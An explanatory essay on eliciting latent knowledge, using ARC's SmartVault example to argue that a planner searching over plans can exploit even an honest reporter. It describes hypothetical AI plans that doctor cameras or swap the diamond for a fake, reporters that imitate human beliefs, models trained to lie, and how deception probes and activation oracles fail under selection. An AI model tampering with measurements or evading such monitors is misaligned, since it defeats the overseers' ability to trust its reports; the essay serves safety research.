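# Why an honest direct translator of a model's latent knowledge can still be exploited by a planner

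## The predictor, the reporter and the planner

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. It starts with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. To predict accurately, the model may have to work out much that the sensors do not show, for instance that somebody is going to tamper with a camera. The problem is to train a second model, the reporter, to give people this hidden information when they ask for it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an alignment theory research group, published the standard statement of the problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge* by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, in December 2021.

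The reporter that ARC hopes for is the "direct translator", which answers questions using the predicting model's own beliefs. Most work on ELK is about how to train one. A planner is any process that searches over possible actions and chooses among them using the outputs of the predictor and the reporter. If a planner uses the reporter's answers to decide which plans are acceptable, a bad plan can still get through, even when the reporter is a direct translator or passes every available check. This can happen without any intent to deceive, simply because the planner searches a great many plans and keeps the ones that receive good answers.

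### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that holds a diamond. The building has many sensors and actuators, and the right combination of actuator movements can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The core of that system is the predictor. It takes in the camera's observations so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Some action sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but the reason for building the system is the many that are not, since they may stop thieves whom no human operator could stop. People can still watch the predicted video and judge whether they like the outcome. In the basic design, engineers train a further model to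 predict these human judgements, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video scores well. For simplicity, the reader can imagine that the search tries every sequence. Christiano and colleagues note that a realistic system would use learned shortcuts, but they do not think this changes the basic picture.

The score depends only on the video, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or makes the camera show an intact room, can score as well as a plan that protects the diamond. More cameras would help to a degree, and ARC thinks installing many independent ones is sensible, but it does not want to rely on them against arbitrarily sophisticated plans. A guard who walks in to check is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the vault incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself.

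ARC's alternative is to draw on the information the predictor uses to forecast the video. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the diamond will look intact on video after a complicated act of tampering, something in its calculations must correspond to the tampering. In that limited sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering, and people could try to get at this information by asking, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

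### From an action sequence to a decision

In ARC's design, the reporter is a second output head on the same neural network. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening and branches off only at the end. One pass through the system runs as follows.

1. The planner proposes an action sequence *a*, given the observations so far, *o*.
2. The predictor computes a latent state *s* from *o* and *a*. This is its internal representation of what will happen in the vault, including events out of the camera's sight.
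3. From *s* the predictor derives *v*, the video that it expects the camera to show.
4. The reporter takes *s* and a question *q*, and returns an answer *r*.
5. The planner discards the plan if *v* looks bad or if *r* is "no". Among the plans that remain it picks the one with the best score.

In symbols, *s* = F(*o*, *a*), *v* = G(*s*) and *r* = R(*q*, *s*). The planner looks for the *a* that gives the highest-scoring *v*, subject to R(*q*, F(*o*, *a*)) = "yes". These formulas leave out uncertainty, although a real predictor would output probabilities. The planner directly varies only *a*, but through *a* it determines *s*. The reporter receives only *s* and the question, and no step checks the actual vault before the decision.

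Engineers can train the reporter only on cases where they have trustworthy answers. In the simplest scheme, they let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can tell what happened in every case and any tampering is obvious. Engineers train and validate the reporter on the latent states from these runs, called the ordinary states. The states that the planner's chosen sequences lead to are called the selected states, and they may not resemble the ordinary ones.

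Even apart from anything the planner does, the reporter is trained on slightly different inputs from those it works with at planning time. Christiano and colleagues make the set-up concrete with a variational autoencoder, a type of network that learns a compressed description of its data. One part of it forecasts the latent state from the earlier video and the actions. Another part infers the latent state using the later video as well, and training penalises differences between the two. The reporter learns from the inferred states, for which people have seen the later video and can label what happened. At planning time there is no later video, so the reporter has to work from forecasts.

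Commenters on *Is ELK enough?* differ on how the planner should use the reporter. One understood ARC's design much as described above, with the planner grading plans by the reporter's answers and, in the simplest case, searching by brute force. Another pictured the planner as a third head on the shared network, trained on people's ratings of its proposals. People would consult the reporter about each proposal's likely consequences before rating it. The two arrangements differ in speed and in which parts of the planner's computation the reporter can access. In both, the reporter's answers help determine which plans are selected, either within a single search or over many rounds of training.

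### Two Bayes nets

ARC's announcement of its report describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report represents each model as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables ("nodes") in which an arrow between two nodes means that the probabilities of one depend on the value of the other. To make a prediction, the predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the action sequence. It then computes the joint probabilities of all the other nodes and outputs those for the second part of the video. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will doctor the camera, the doctoring has to appear somewhere in the joint probabilities it computed.

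People have a net with different nodes. It might contain a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have one node for every position (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position.

A direct translator converts from one net to the other. It searches the positions for the diamond, checks which of the human options its coordinates fall under, and sets the human node to that option. Coordinates within the walls give "inside the vault", and very distant ones give "out of the country". It then answers the question from the human nodes, as a person who had the right values for them would.

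ARC fears that training will instead produce a human simulator, a reporter that uses only the video (observed and predicted) and the action sequence to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The two reporters compare as follows for three plans that all end with a diamond on the screen, assuming people cannot detect the tampering or the swap.

| Plan | Where the latent state puts the diamond | Human simulator: "still on the pedestal?" | Direct translator: "still on the pedestal?" |
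|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the robber | On the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor the camera while the robber leaves with the diamond | In the robber's pack | Yes | No |
| Put a fake on the pedestal | Somewhere else | Yes | No |

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real network reasons by tidy inference in a single Bayes net. They argue that realistic predictors will probably do something similar some of the time, so a solution to ELK would have to handle this case among others.

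People are never fooled on the ordinary states, so both reporters give the same answers there and training does not directly favor the translator. ARC spends much of its report looking for a training method that does. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies that could handle its existing counterexamples, including tampering that the predictor correctly anticipates while nothing looks suspicious in the human net. The distinction is still used for language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, explains ELK with the same two reporters. The rest of the argument here assumes that this problem is solved and that the reporter is not a human simulator.

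### Two readings of "direct translator"

That supposition can mean two things. On the strong reading, the reporter is an ideal direct translator. On every state, it gives the answer that the predictor's beliefs imply, where "beliefs" are just the probabilities in the latent state. This definition is demanding and not entirely clear. Christiano and colleagues say that they cannot precisely specify what the translating functions should do, or even why one should expect such functions to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human net both correspond to reality, so a translator could in principle go from the predictor's net to reality and then from reality to the human net. This seems unproblematic for a diamond at known coordinates.

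On the weaker reading, the reporter is a learned direct translator. It matches the ideal one on the states where engineers trained and checked it, but is not guaranteed to match it elsewhere. Checking answers can establish no more than this. Christiano and colleagues imagine, in passing, a translator that tests for a diamond by comparing the 38th node of the predictor's net with the 187th. Such a test could agree with the human concept on every ordinary state but disagree with it on a state the planner selects.

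*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents cannot guarantee an honest one, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The theorem does not imply that dishonesty is likely. A learned translator may well be very good, but its performance on the training set does not prove that it is.

The central claim that a planner can exploit an honest direct translator therefore has two versions. A learned direct translator can give wrong answers on selected states, returning "yes" where the predictor's beliefs imply "no". An ideal direct translator, by definition, always reports those beliefs correctly, but it can still let a bad plan through because the beliefs may be false or because people may not ask about what matters.

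*Is ELK enough?* gives an example of an ideal translator failing. A plan feeds every sensor the data it would have received had the vault done nothing, and never undoes the deception, so the real diamond no longer affects any future observation. A predictor that tracks only what it needs to predict observations could then use its single diamond variable to represent the diamond in the fake feed. An ideal translator of that variable would report that the diamond is in the vault, regardless of where the real diamond is.

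Roughly, ARC's test of success is that the reporter must not give an answer that the model unambiguously knows to be worse than another, so a false "yes" that results from the predictor's own mistake does not fail the test. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also proves that being honest and being truthful are equivalent for an agent that is capable enough and well enough informed. But a planner that searches widely may find states where the predictor is not well enough informed.

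In ARC's report, Christiano and colleagues do not claim to have dealt with this problem. They hope that a working reporter would permit "the same powerful optimization" as before, without the incentive to undermine the sensors. But the topics they leave aside include the incentives of powerful optimizers and "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes for it. Both issues arise again when the reporter is used inside a search.

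### Where a bad plan can get through

The worst error is for the reporter to answer "safe" when the diamond is not, because the owner can then lose the diamond. A false "no" only leads the owner to reject a usable plan. But a bad plan can also pass when the reporter's answer is true, or when it is neither clearly true nor clearly false.

1. The reporter's translation can be wrong. The latent state puts the diamond in the robber's pack, and the reporter returns "on the pedestal" all the same. Only a learned direct translator can fail in this way.

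2. The predictor's beliefs can be wrong. The latent state itself puts the diamond on the pedestal, and the diamond is elsewhere. A faithful reporter passes the mistake on. Christiano and colleagues allow for this when they note that a human operator may sometimes devise tampering that fools the AI too.

3. People can ask the wrong questions. The diamond really is on the pedestal, the reporter correctly returns "yes", and the plan has done some other harm that nobody asked about. ARC's own interest is in narrow elicitation, that is, in questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers, and some harms do not show up under such questions. One of its examples is a ten-second advertisement, chosen with such skill that five years later the viewer decides to devote his time to making paperclips. He could look back over everything that had happened to him and notice nothing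 amiss.

4. The human concept can have no clear application. Suppose a plan replaces the atoms of the diamond one at a time, over many years, with new carbon atoms. Whether "the diamond" is still on the pedestal at the end is unclear, however accurate the predictor and however faithful the reporter. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside as non-central examples of theft, which is reasonable when the aim is to find unambiguous failures of a training method. The planner's search has no such restriction unless somebody builds one in.

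## Why correct answers on ordinary states do not settle the answers elsewhere

Many different reporters answer correctly on every ordinary state. Changing one such reporter's answer on a state that appears in neither the training data nor the validation data does not affect its training loss or validation score, because both are computed only on those data. With one yes/no question and *k* states outside the ordinary set, 2ᵏ reporters answer correctly on every ordinary state, but only one of them matches the ideal direct translator everywhere.

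This count alone is a weak argument. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, does not select among the 2ᵏ reporters at random, and it would be unlikely to produce a network that flips its answer on one arbitrary state. The more plausible alternatives to a direct translator are reporters that follow a simple rule and give the same answers as direct translation wherever people can check.

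Christiano and colleagues find reporters that fit the training labels but can answer wrongly elsewhere, even after they make the training data much richer. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the result. People could perhaps find a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator's labels then count against a reporter that imitates the observer, but not against one that checks all hundred vulnerabilities and reasons from the video and the actions as well as any person could. That reporter still returns "yes" if a plan corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that nobody knows about. Engineers could use AI assistants to teach people more science, but a reporter that reasons as well as people with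 the new science would then fit the labels. Each enlargement of the training data turns some selected states into ordinary ones, but the reporters that still fit the labels can disagree about the rest.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reproduces this ambiguity in a game simple enough to separate the candidate rules. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the true bit to a user who claims to be an ally and the opposite bit to a user who claims to be a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the model's internal activations, to recover the true bit from ally conversations. In those conversations the true bit is also the prescribed answer, so training the probe to find the truth is identical to training it to find the prescribed answer. In rival conversations, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth.

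The standard score for such probes is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order. One set of models consisted of copies of Gemma-2-9B trained with reinforcement learning until they answered every rival falsely. The probe trained on ally conversations scored an average of 0.006 as a detector of truth on these models' rival conversations, and therefore 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The truth was still recoverable, since a probe trained on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 on the same activations. That second probe had about twice as many examples, and it had correct labels for rival conversations, whereas engineers lack correct labels for selected states.

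In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probes still tracked the true bit, with scores of 0.815 and 0.969. The ally labels were compatible with both these successes and the failures. The game is narrow, with single-character answers and the bit stated in the prompt, so a successful probe may only have read a copy of the input that the model had retained. But the ambiguity comes from the labels, and it arises wherever two candidate labels agree on all the training data.

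### A reporter that stops too early

Since answers on ordinary states cannot distinguish the reporters, Christiano and colleagues also look for differences in how reporters compute their answers. One of their proposals is to penalize dependence on "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes later. The predictor computes the variables about the diamond first and the predicted video last. A direct translator needs the variables about the diamond, whereas a human simulator needs the video.

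Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen later rips. Asked whether the diamond is still there, a direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. A human simulator cannot answer until the predictor has worked out whether the rip will show on the video. Training could exploit this difference by penalizing each reporter for all the predictor's computation behind the variables it reads. The penalty would also have to cover the reporter's own computation, or a reporter could read only the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work.

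The penalty rewards any reporter that can stop early. Let A be "the diamond is safe" and let B be "people will believe that the diamond is safe". A direct translator reads the predictor's variables until they establish A or rule it out, then returns "yes" or "no" accordingly. Another reporter could also return "no" when the variables rule A out, but return "yes" as soon as they establish "A or B".

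This reporter makes no mistakes on ordinary states. People are never fooled there, so B is true only when A is true, and "A or B" has the same truth value as A. The reporter also never has to read further than the translator, because whatever establishes A also establishes "A or B". Looking for the extra argument takes some computation, but Christiano and colleagues answer that, in a very large predictor, working out one more variable may take so much computation that even a small chance of avoiding it justifies a long search. If stopping early ever saves computation on the training set, training can select the "A or B" reporter over the translator.

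It fails on a plan that unfolds as follows.

1. A robber doctors the camera so that it will show the diamond in place whatever happens.
2. The robber checks whether he can take the diamond without anyone finding out, and will go ahead only if he can.
3. He takes the diamond.

Once the predictor computes step 1, its variables establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will steal it. The "A or B" reporter stops there and returns "yes", while a direct translator continues to step 3 and returns "no".

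This reporter differs from a human simulator because it translates directly in the many situations where the predictor determines where the diamond is before it determines what people will believe. It therefore still has to learn all the parameters that specify direct translation. Such a network would contain the translator that engineers want, along with a shortcut that they do not want. Engineers might be able to separate the two, for instance by training several reporters jointly, but they do not yet have a method for doing so.

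*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of the 197 proposals sent to its contest, contains a more general form of the counterexample. Several entrants proposed penalizing a reporter for how many of the predictor's activations it depends on. On some inputs, a reporter that can choose which activations to read may need fewer of them to determine what people will believe than to determine what is true, and on those inputs it will give the dishonest answer. Others proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter reads it. The Center expects that in practice the best compressor would do something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others.

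These thought experiments do not establish how often training would produce such a mixture. In them, though, the mixture is a natural result of reasonable training choices, unlike an arbitrary flipped answer. It would also qualify as a learned direct translator, since it is right on every ordinary state and probably on many others.

### The dictionary

A reporter can also fail without taking a shortcut through human beliefs. Christiano and colleagues compare a direct translator to a dictionary between the predictor's variables and human ones. One entry, for example, might compare the 38th node with the 187th. An entry works only while its nodes have the meanings listed in the dictionary.

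ARC hoped to use this fragility in training. If engineers alter the predictor, a direct translator returns gibberish, while a human simulator works as before. Training could therefore favor reporters that work with few predictors. The counterexample is a reporter that checks whether the predictor is the expected one, simulates a human if it is, and returns nonsense if it is not. Training would favor this reporter because it works with only one predictor, even though it is dishonest.

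The fragility matters for a planner even when nobody alters the predictor, because a plan can change what the predictor has to represent. Suppose that the 38th node identifies the object on the pedestal and the 187th identifies the object that the vault's tracking system is following. In every ordinary run the system follows the diamond, so the two nodes are equal exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal. If a plan puts a fake on the pedestal and switches the tracking system to the fake, the two nodes are equal and the dictionary returns "yes", although other variables in the same latent state represent the diamond as being in the robber's pack. One could say that the 187th node changed its meaning or that it never meant "the diamond", and ordinary runs give engineers no way to decide between these readings.

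The place where the predictor stores a fact can also change. The Alignment Research Center imagines a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in some internal language. The position of a given kind of fact on the list might depend on which other facts the predictor has worked out, and in what order. The reporter could not rely on a fixed position, so it would need a procedure for finding the relevant claim, and that procedure could fail on an unfamiliar kind of list.

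A reporter that answers correctly on ordinary states can still answer incorrectly on states close to them. If a predictor represents a situation as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" into one of them changes the list only slightly but may change the situation a lot. Even the ideal direct translator would then have to switch from "yes" to "no" between neighboring states. It would therefore violate a requirement suggested by some entrants in the contest, that the reporter's answers should change only slightly when the predictor's activations change slightly.

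The evidence so far is mixed on how far real networks behave like this. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen versions of an instruction in its system prompt without changing the weights. A probe trained under one version, and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival conversations under the other fourteen, so this dictionary held up well. Jayabahu also trained a fresh probe on the ally conversations for each version, and these probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival conversations. Under one version, the old and fresh probes were both 100% accurate on ally conversations held back from training, yet they scored 0.986 and 0.080 on the same rival conversations. In this experiment, the model's representation of the bit was fairly stable, but training did not reliably produce the same dictionary.

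Changes to the weights can matter more. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama models before and after the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. It took probes trained on plain true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer for one that the user prefers. The probes scored 0.74 on both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter base models, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively on the chat versions. The chat training had moved the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods. Engineers who keep training a predictor after validating its reporter would therefore need to check the reporter again.

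### What a clean validation run establishes

Suppose engineers test a reporter on 10,000 ordinary states, drawn independently, and find no errors. If the reporter's true error rate on such states is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. This gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3 in 10,000. In general, *n* independent checks with no errors give a bound of about 3/*n*. For many uses of a classifier, this would be more than enough.

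It leaves plenty of room for rare errors, however.

| True error rate on ordinary states | Chance of no errors in 10,000 checks | Clean checks needed for a 95% bound at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 3,000,000 |

A reporter that gives one false "safe" answer in 100,000 passes the check about nine times out of ten. Whether that error rate is low enough depends on how the planner chooses among plans, because a wide search can make a rare error common among the plans it accepts.

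The bound is also looser for false "safe" answers, the errors that matter most. These can occur only when the diamond is not safe, so a reporter that always answered "safe" would pass a validation set that contained no thefts. If the diamond is not safe in 1% of the 10,000 checked states, the engineers have tested only 100 times whether the reporter detects a loss. With no errors in those 100 checks, the upper bound on the rate of false "safe" answers when the diamond is gone is about 3%.

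A data set can contain far fewer independent checks than examples. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into short computer programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a list that contains a diamond. The training data include 5,000 trusted programs, in which nothing has interfered with the measurements. These all come from 29 hand-written templates for actions, while the harder programs also draw on another 76. If a classifier relies on a pattern specific to the 29 templates, another 10,000 programs from the same templates will not reveal this, so they test how it handles new kinds of action much less thoroughly than 10,000 independent checks would.

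Even with perfect independence, the bound covers only states drawn from the same source as the checked ones. A reporter could be right on every ordinary state and wrong on every selected state, and the calculation would be the same. To conclude anything about its answers on selected states, engineers need either labels for some of those states or a reason to think the reporter generalizes.

### How trained readers of model internals perform elsewhere

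Experiments give some reason to think that reporters do generalize, though not reliably. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name is "Bob". In arithmetic, for example, a model in the Bob setting accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. They trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in the Alice setting and tested them on the hardest quarter in the Bob setting. This resembles the position of ARC's engineers, who can train only on the easy cases. A probe could again fit the training labels in two ways, by finding the correct answer or by finding what the model was about to output.

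The probes mostly found the correct answer. The best method scored 0.79 on average, between a floor of 0.53 for probes trained to give the mistaken answers and a ceiling of 0.87 for probes trained on correct answers to hard questions in the Alice setting. It thus recovered about 75% of the gap, ranging from 92% for judging the sentiment of reviews to 40% for science questions. (In two further data sets, the floor and ceiling were too close together for the percentage to mean much.) A probe on the last layer trained with correct labels from the Bob setting scored 0.862, almost the same as in the Alice setting, so missing information was not the main obstacle.

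Another result from Mallen and colleagues matters more for the value of validation. Among probes trained on labels, a high score on easy Alice questions was a poor guide to the score on hard Bob questions. Some probes on the later layers reproduced the model's output. For two methods that looked for consistency between a statement and its negation instead of training on labels, the easy score was a better guide to the hard score, but these methods were less accurate. Mallen and colleagues could see which probes had gone wrong because they had the Bob labels, but engineers with a real reporter would have only the equivalent of the easy Alice questions.

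In one data set from Roger and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and sometimes sets out to deceive the auditor instead. They trained probes on simple stories without deception, then tested whether the probes could separate real successes from faked ones in the other stories. The probes scored significantly below 0.5, so they tended to rank faked successes above real ones. A probe trained with the true labels was almost perfect. Roger and colleagues explain that their trusted examples fit both the intended rule, "the outcome is good", and another rule, "all the measurements will look good", and that nothing in those examples favors the intended one. Another method, which also used cases where the measurements disagreed, did best on the stories but was still far from perfect.

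Ying and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern of high scores near the training data and failures that are hard to anticipate, along with evidence that broader training helps. They trained separate probes on Llama-3.3-70B with statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and worked well on the other kinds, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. They did as badly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one. The activations therefore contained a general direction for truth that the narrower training sets had failed to isolate.

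*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes for detecting deceptive text score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but become fragile when the distribution shifts. After a variety of writing styles was added to the training data, average scores were between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles the probes had not seen. This is evidence that probes need not fail outside their training data, which is encouraging for ordinary monitoring, but it helps less with a planner. Engineers know that writing style varies, so they can include different styles in training. To cover the states a planner selects in the same way, they would need to know which features of a strange plan might confuse the reporter, and to have correct labels for examples with those features.

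A linear probe returns a single score, whereas ARC's reporter has to answer questions. The closest existing systems to the reporter are activation oracles. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to accept another model's activations as part of their input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. They used about a million training examples, including questions about system prompts, yes/no classification and predicting nearby text. They then applied the oracles to models fine-tuned to hold information that never appears in the input text. The oracles had seen no activations from such models during training.

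In one test, the models hinted at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, the models followed a hidden instruction, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On questions about the favorite foods and sports of invented people, oracles for open models were correct about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without any oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was correct 35% of the time. The highest possible score on that test is unclear because the fine-tuned models themselves recalled the facts unreliably when a question took a different form. More varied training data improved the results on most tests.

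The oracles do generalize, but not reliably enough for anyone to safely accept a plan based on their answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrongly, and that they usually answer even when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, worked on these weaknesses and on an ambiguity they call text inversion, in which an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. When the text gives away the answer, this is indistinguishable from reading the model's internal reasoning. They therefore wrote new training questions that were hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the activations. This change improved the oracles more than any other, raising their chance-adjusted benchmark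 score from 0.244 to 0.310. All the changes together raised it to 0.435. Training data that separate two ways of answering therefore help, provided that someone has identified the unwanted way and can construct the data. Further training on narrow tasks did not make the oracles better than simple linear probes.

They also found that an oracle's answers can be useless even when its output probabilities carry a good signal. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's yes/no answers were right 50% of the time, which is chance, because it nearly always answered "no". Yet its AUROC, calculated from the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no", was 0.83. Engineers could recover much of this signal by changing the threshold at which an output counts as "yes". But they would have to set the threshold on ordinary states, and the right threshold may differ for selected ones.

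Asking several times helps as well. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the agreed answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. A planner could treat the other cases as "no", but it would lose many good plans. It would also still accept some false answers, since ten samples from one oracle can share the same mistake.

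All these scores are averages over examples collected or generated for a test, so even a perfect score would cover only similar examples. Roger and colleagues point out that they used fixed data sets, with no optimization pressure to evade detection. They suggest that later work test the classifiers against reinforcement learning agents that have an incentive to avoid actions the classifiers would flag. A planner that discards every plan that gets a "no" from the reporter puts similar pressure on the reporter.

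## How a planner's search finds the reporter's errors

Suppose the SmartVault's planner draws plans at random, asks the reporter about each one, and carries out the first that gets the answer "safe". Say only 1 random plan in 1,000,000 protects the diamond from a robbery. The reporter recognizes every such plan, and it gives a false "safe" answer to only 1 plan in 100,000.

Among 1,000,000 plans, on average, 1 works and 10 bad plans get a false "safe" answer from the reporter. The planner cannot tell these 11 apart, and each is equally likely to come up first, so it picks a bad plan 10 times in 11, even though the reporter is right about 99.999% of all plans.

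The planner can find the reporter's errors without modeling the reporter or preferring bad plans. It discards the 999,989 or so plans for which the reporter correctly answers "no", which are nearly all of the cases that made the reporter look accurate.

If a share *g* of plans is good and a share *e* gets a false "safe" answer, the chance that the accepted plan is bad is *e*/(*e* + *g*). With *e* fixed at 1 in 100,000, that chance depends only on how rare good plans are. For the same reason, most positive results in screening for a very rare disease can be false.

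| Share of plans that protect the diamond | Chance that the accepted plan is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99% |

The same reporter is thus safe to use on an easy task but nearly useless on the hard tasks the owner built the system to do. To reduce the chance of picking a bad plan to 1% when only 1 plan in 1,000,000 is good, the engineers would need a false "safe" rate of about 1 in 100 million. Establishing that rate would take about 300 million checks without a false "safe".

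Asking the same reporter again does not help if it always gives the same answer to the same latent state. A second reporter with the same error rate would help much more if its errors were independent of the first one's. Only 1 plan in 10 billion would then get a false "safe" answer from both, and about 1 accepted plan in 10,000 would be bad. But two reporters trained on the same labels may well share mistakes. If the second repeats one in ten of the first one's false "safe" answers, half of the plans that pass both are bad.

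### How much selection can raise an error rate

The example is a special case of a general bound. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability that the planner draws plan *a* on a single try, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that *a* is the plan it finally picks. Let *E* be the set of plans that get a false "safe" answer, with total probability ε under *P*. Let *c* be the largest factor by which selection raises any plan's probability, so that *Q*(*a*) ≤ *c* · *P*(*a*) for every *a*. Adding up over the plans in *E* gives

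*Q*(*E*) = Σ *Q*(*a*) ≤ *c* · Σ *P*(*a*) = *c*ε.

The error rate among selected plans is at most *c* times the original error rate. This bound holds regardless of why the planner prefers some plans to others or where a false answer comes from, so it also covers errors in the predictor.

If a planner draws *n* plans independently and picks one by any rule, *c* is at most *n*. The planner can only pick plan *a* if it has drawn it, and the chance of drawing it at least once in *n* tries is at most *n* · *P*(*a*). The chance of a bad pick is therefore at most *n*ε.

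The planner in the example has no fixed *n*. It accepts 1.1 plans in 100,000 and picks among them in proportion to their original probabilities, so it raises the probability of each by a factor of 1/0.000011, or about 90,909. Multiplying this factor by ε gives a bound of 10/11, which is exact here because selection raises the probability of every false "safe" plan by the full factor.

Now give the same planner a limit of *n* draws, and let it do nothing if no plan gets a "safe" answer.

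| Plans drawn (*n*) | Bound on the chance of a bad pick (*n*ε) | Actual chance of a bad pick | Chance of a good pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 61% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | none | 91% | 9% |

The bound is uninformative once *n* reaches 1/ε, here 100,000 draws, because every probability is at most 1. An owner could keep the search small enough for the bound to be reassuring, but a search of 1,000 plans finds a good one only about once in 1,000 searches. Christiano and colleagues worry that selecting incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences may be very effective, and that people may then have strong incentives to build systems that search widely.

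In practice, engineers know only an upper limit on ε from validation. If 10,000 checks without an error limit ε to 3 in 10,000, the bound guarantees less than a 1% chance of a bad pick only up to 33 draws, and from about 3,300 draws it guarantees nothing. If a planner searches all *N* equally likely plans and always picks the same one, *c* equals *N*, and the bound is below 1 only if the reporter makes no false "safe" errors.

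The planner can still choose well when the bound is empty. If 1 plan in 100 is good, the filtering planner stops after about 100 draws on average, *c* is about 100, and the chance of a bad pick is 0.1%, even if the space of plans is huge. Bad picks become a problem when good plans are rarer than errors, or when the planner's rule favors the errors.

### Leaving the checked distribution

So far ε has been the error rate on the plans the planner draws, but engineers measured it on ordinary states. If the planner draws from a different distribution, *n*ε computed with the measured ε is not a valid bound. A plan that could never come up in ordinary runs has *P*(*a*) = 0 under the distribution used to measure ε, so the factor *c* is infinite, and the bound fails even for a planner that draws a single plan.

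The two effects compound, because selection also favors unfamiliar plans. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the planner's proposals is of a kind that never came up in validation, and that the reporter wrongly answers "safe" to one in ten of these. The rates for all other plans are as before. Among 1,000,000 proposals, about 100 unfamiliar plans and 10 familiar ones get a false "safe" answer, and 1 plan works. The accepted plan is bad 99% of the time, and 90% of accepted plans are unfamiliar, although unfamiliar plans make up only 0.1% of the proposals.

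More validation on ordinary states would reduce the 10 familiar errors but not the 100 unfamiliar ones. Engineers might restrict the planner to proposals that resemble those already checked, but this would also rule out any good plan unlike them.

### Planners that filter, maximize or learn

The planner in the example is a filter that accepts any plan that gets a "safe" answer and does not rank those that do. As it searches longer, its chance of ending up with a bad plan levels off at *e*/(*e* + *g*).

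A maximizer ranks plans by a graded score, such as the probability that the reporter assigns to "safe", and takes the highest. Each further plan it considers is another chance to find a larger overestimate, so the error can keep growing as the search widens. ARC's planner discards plans that get a "no" from the reporter, then ranks the rest by their predicted video. The ranking may make matters worse, because a plan that feeds the camera a recording of a quiet room could well score higher than one that shows a struggle with a robber. In a search of 1,000,000 plans, about 11 pass the reporter and only one of those works. If the fakes look better on screen, the planner will almost always choose one of them instead.

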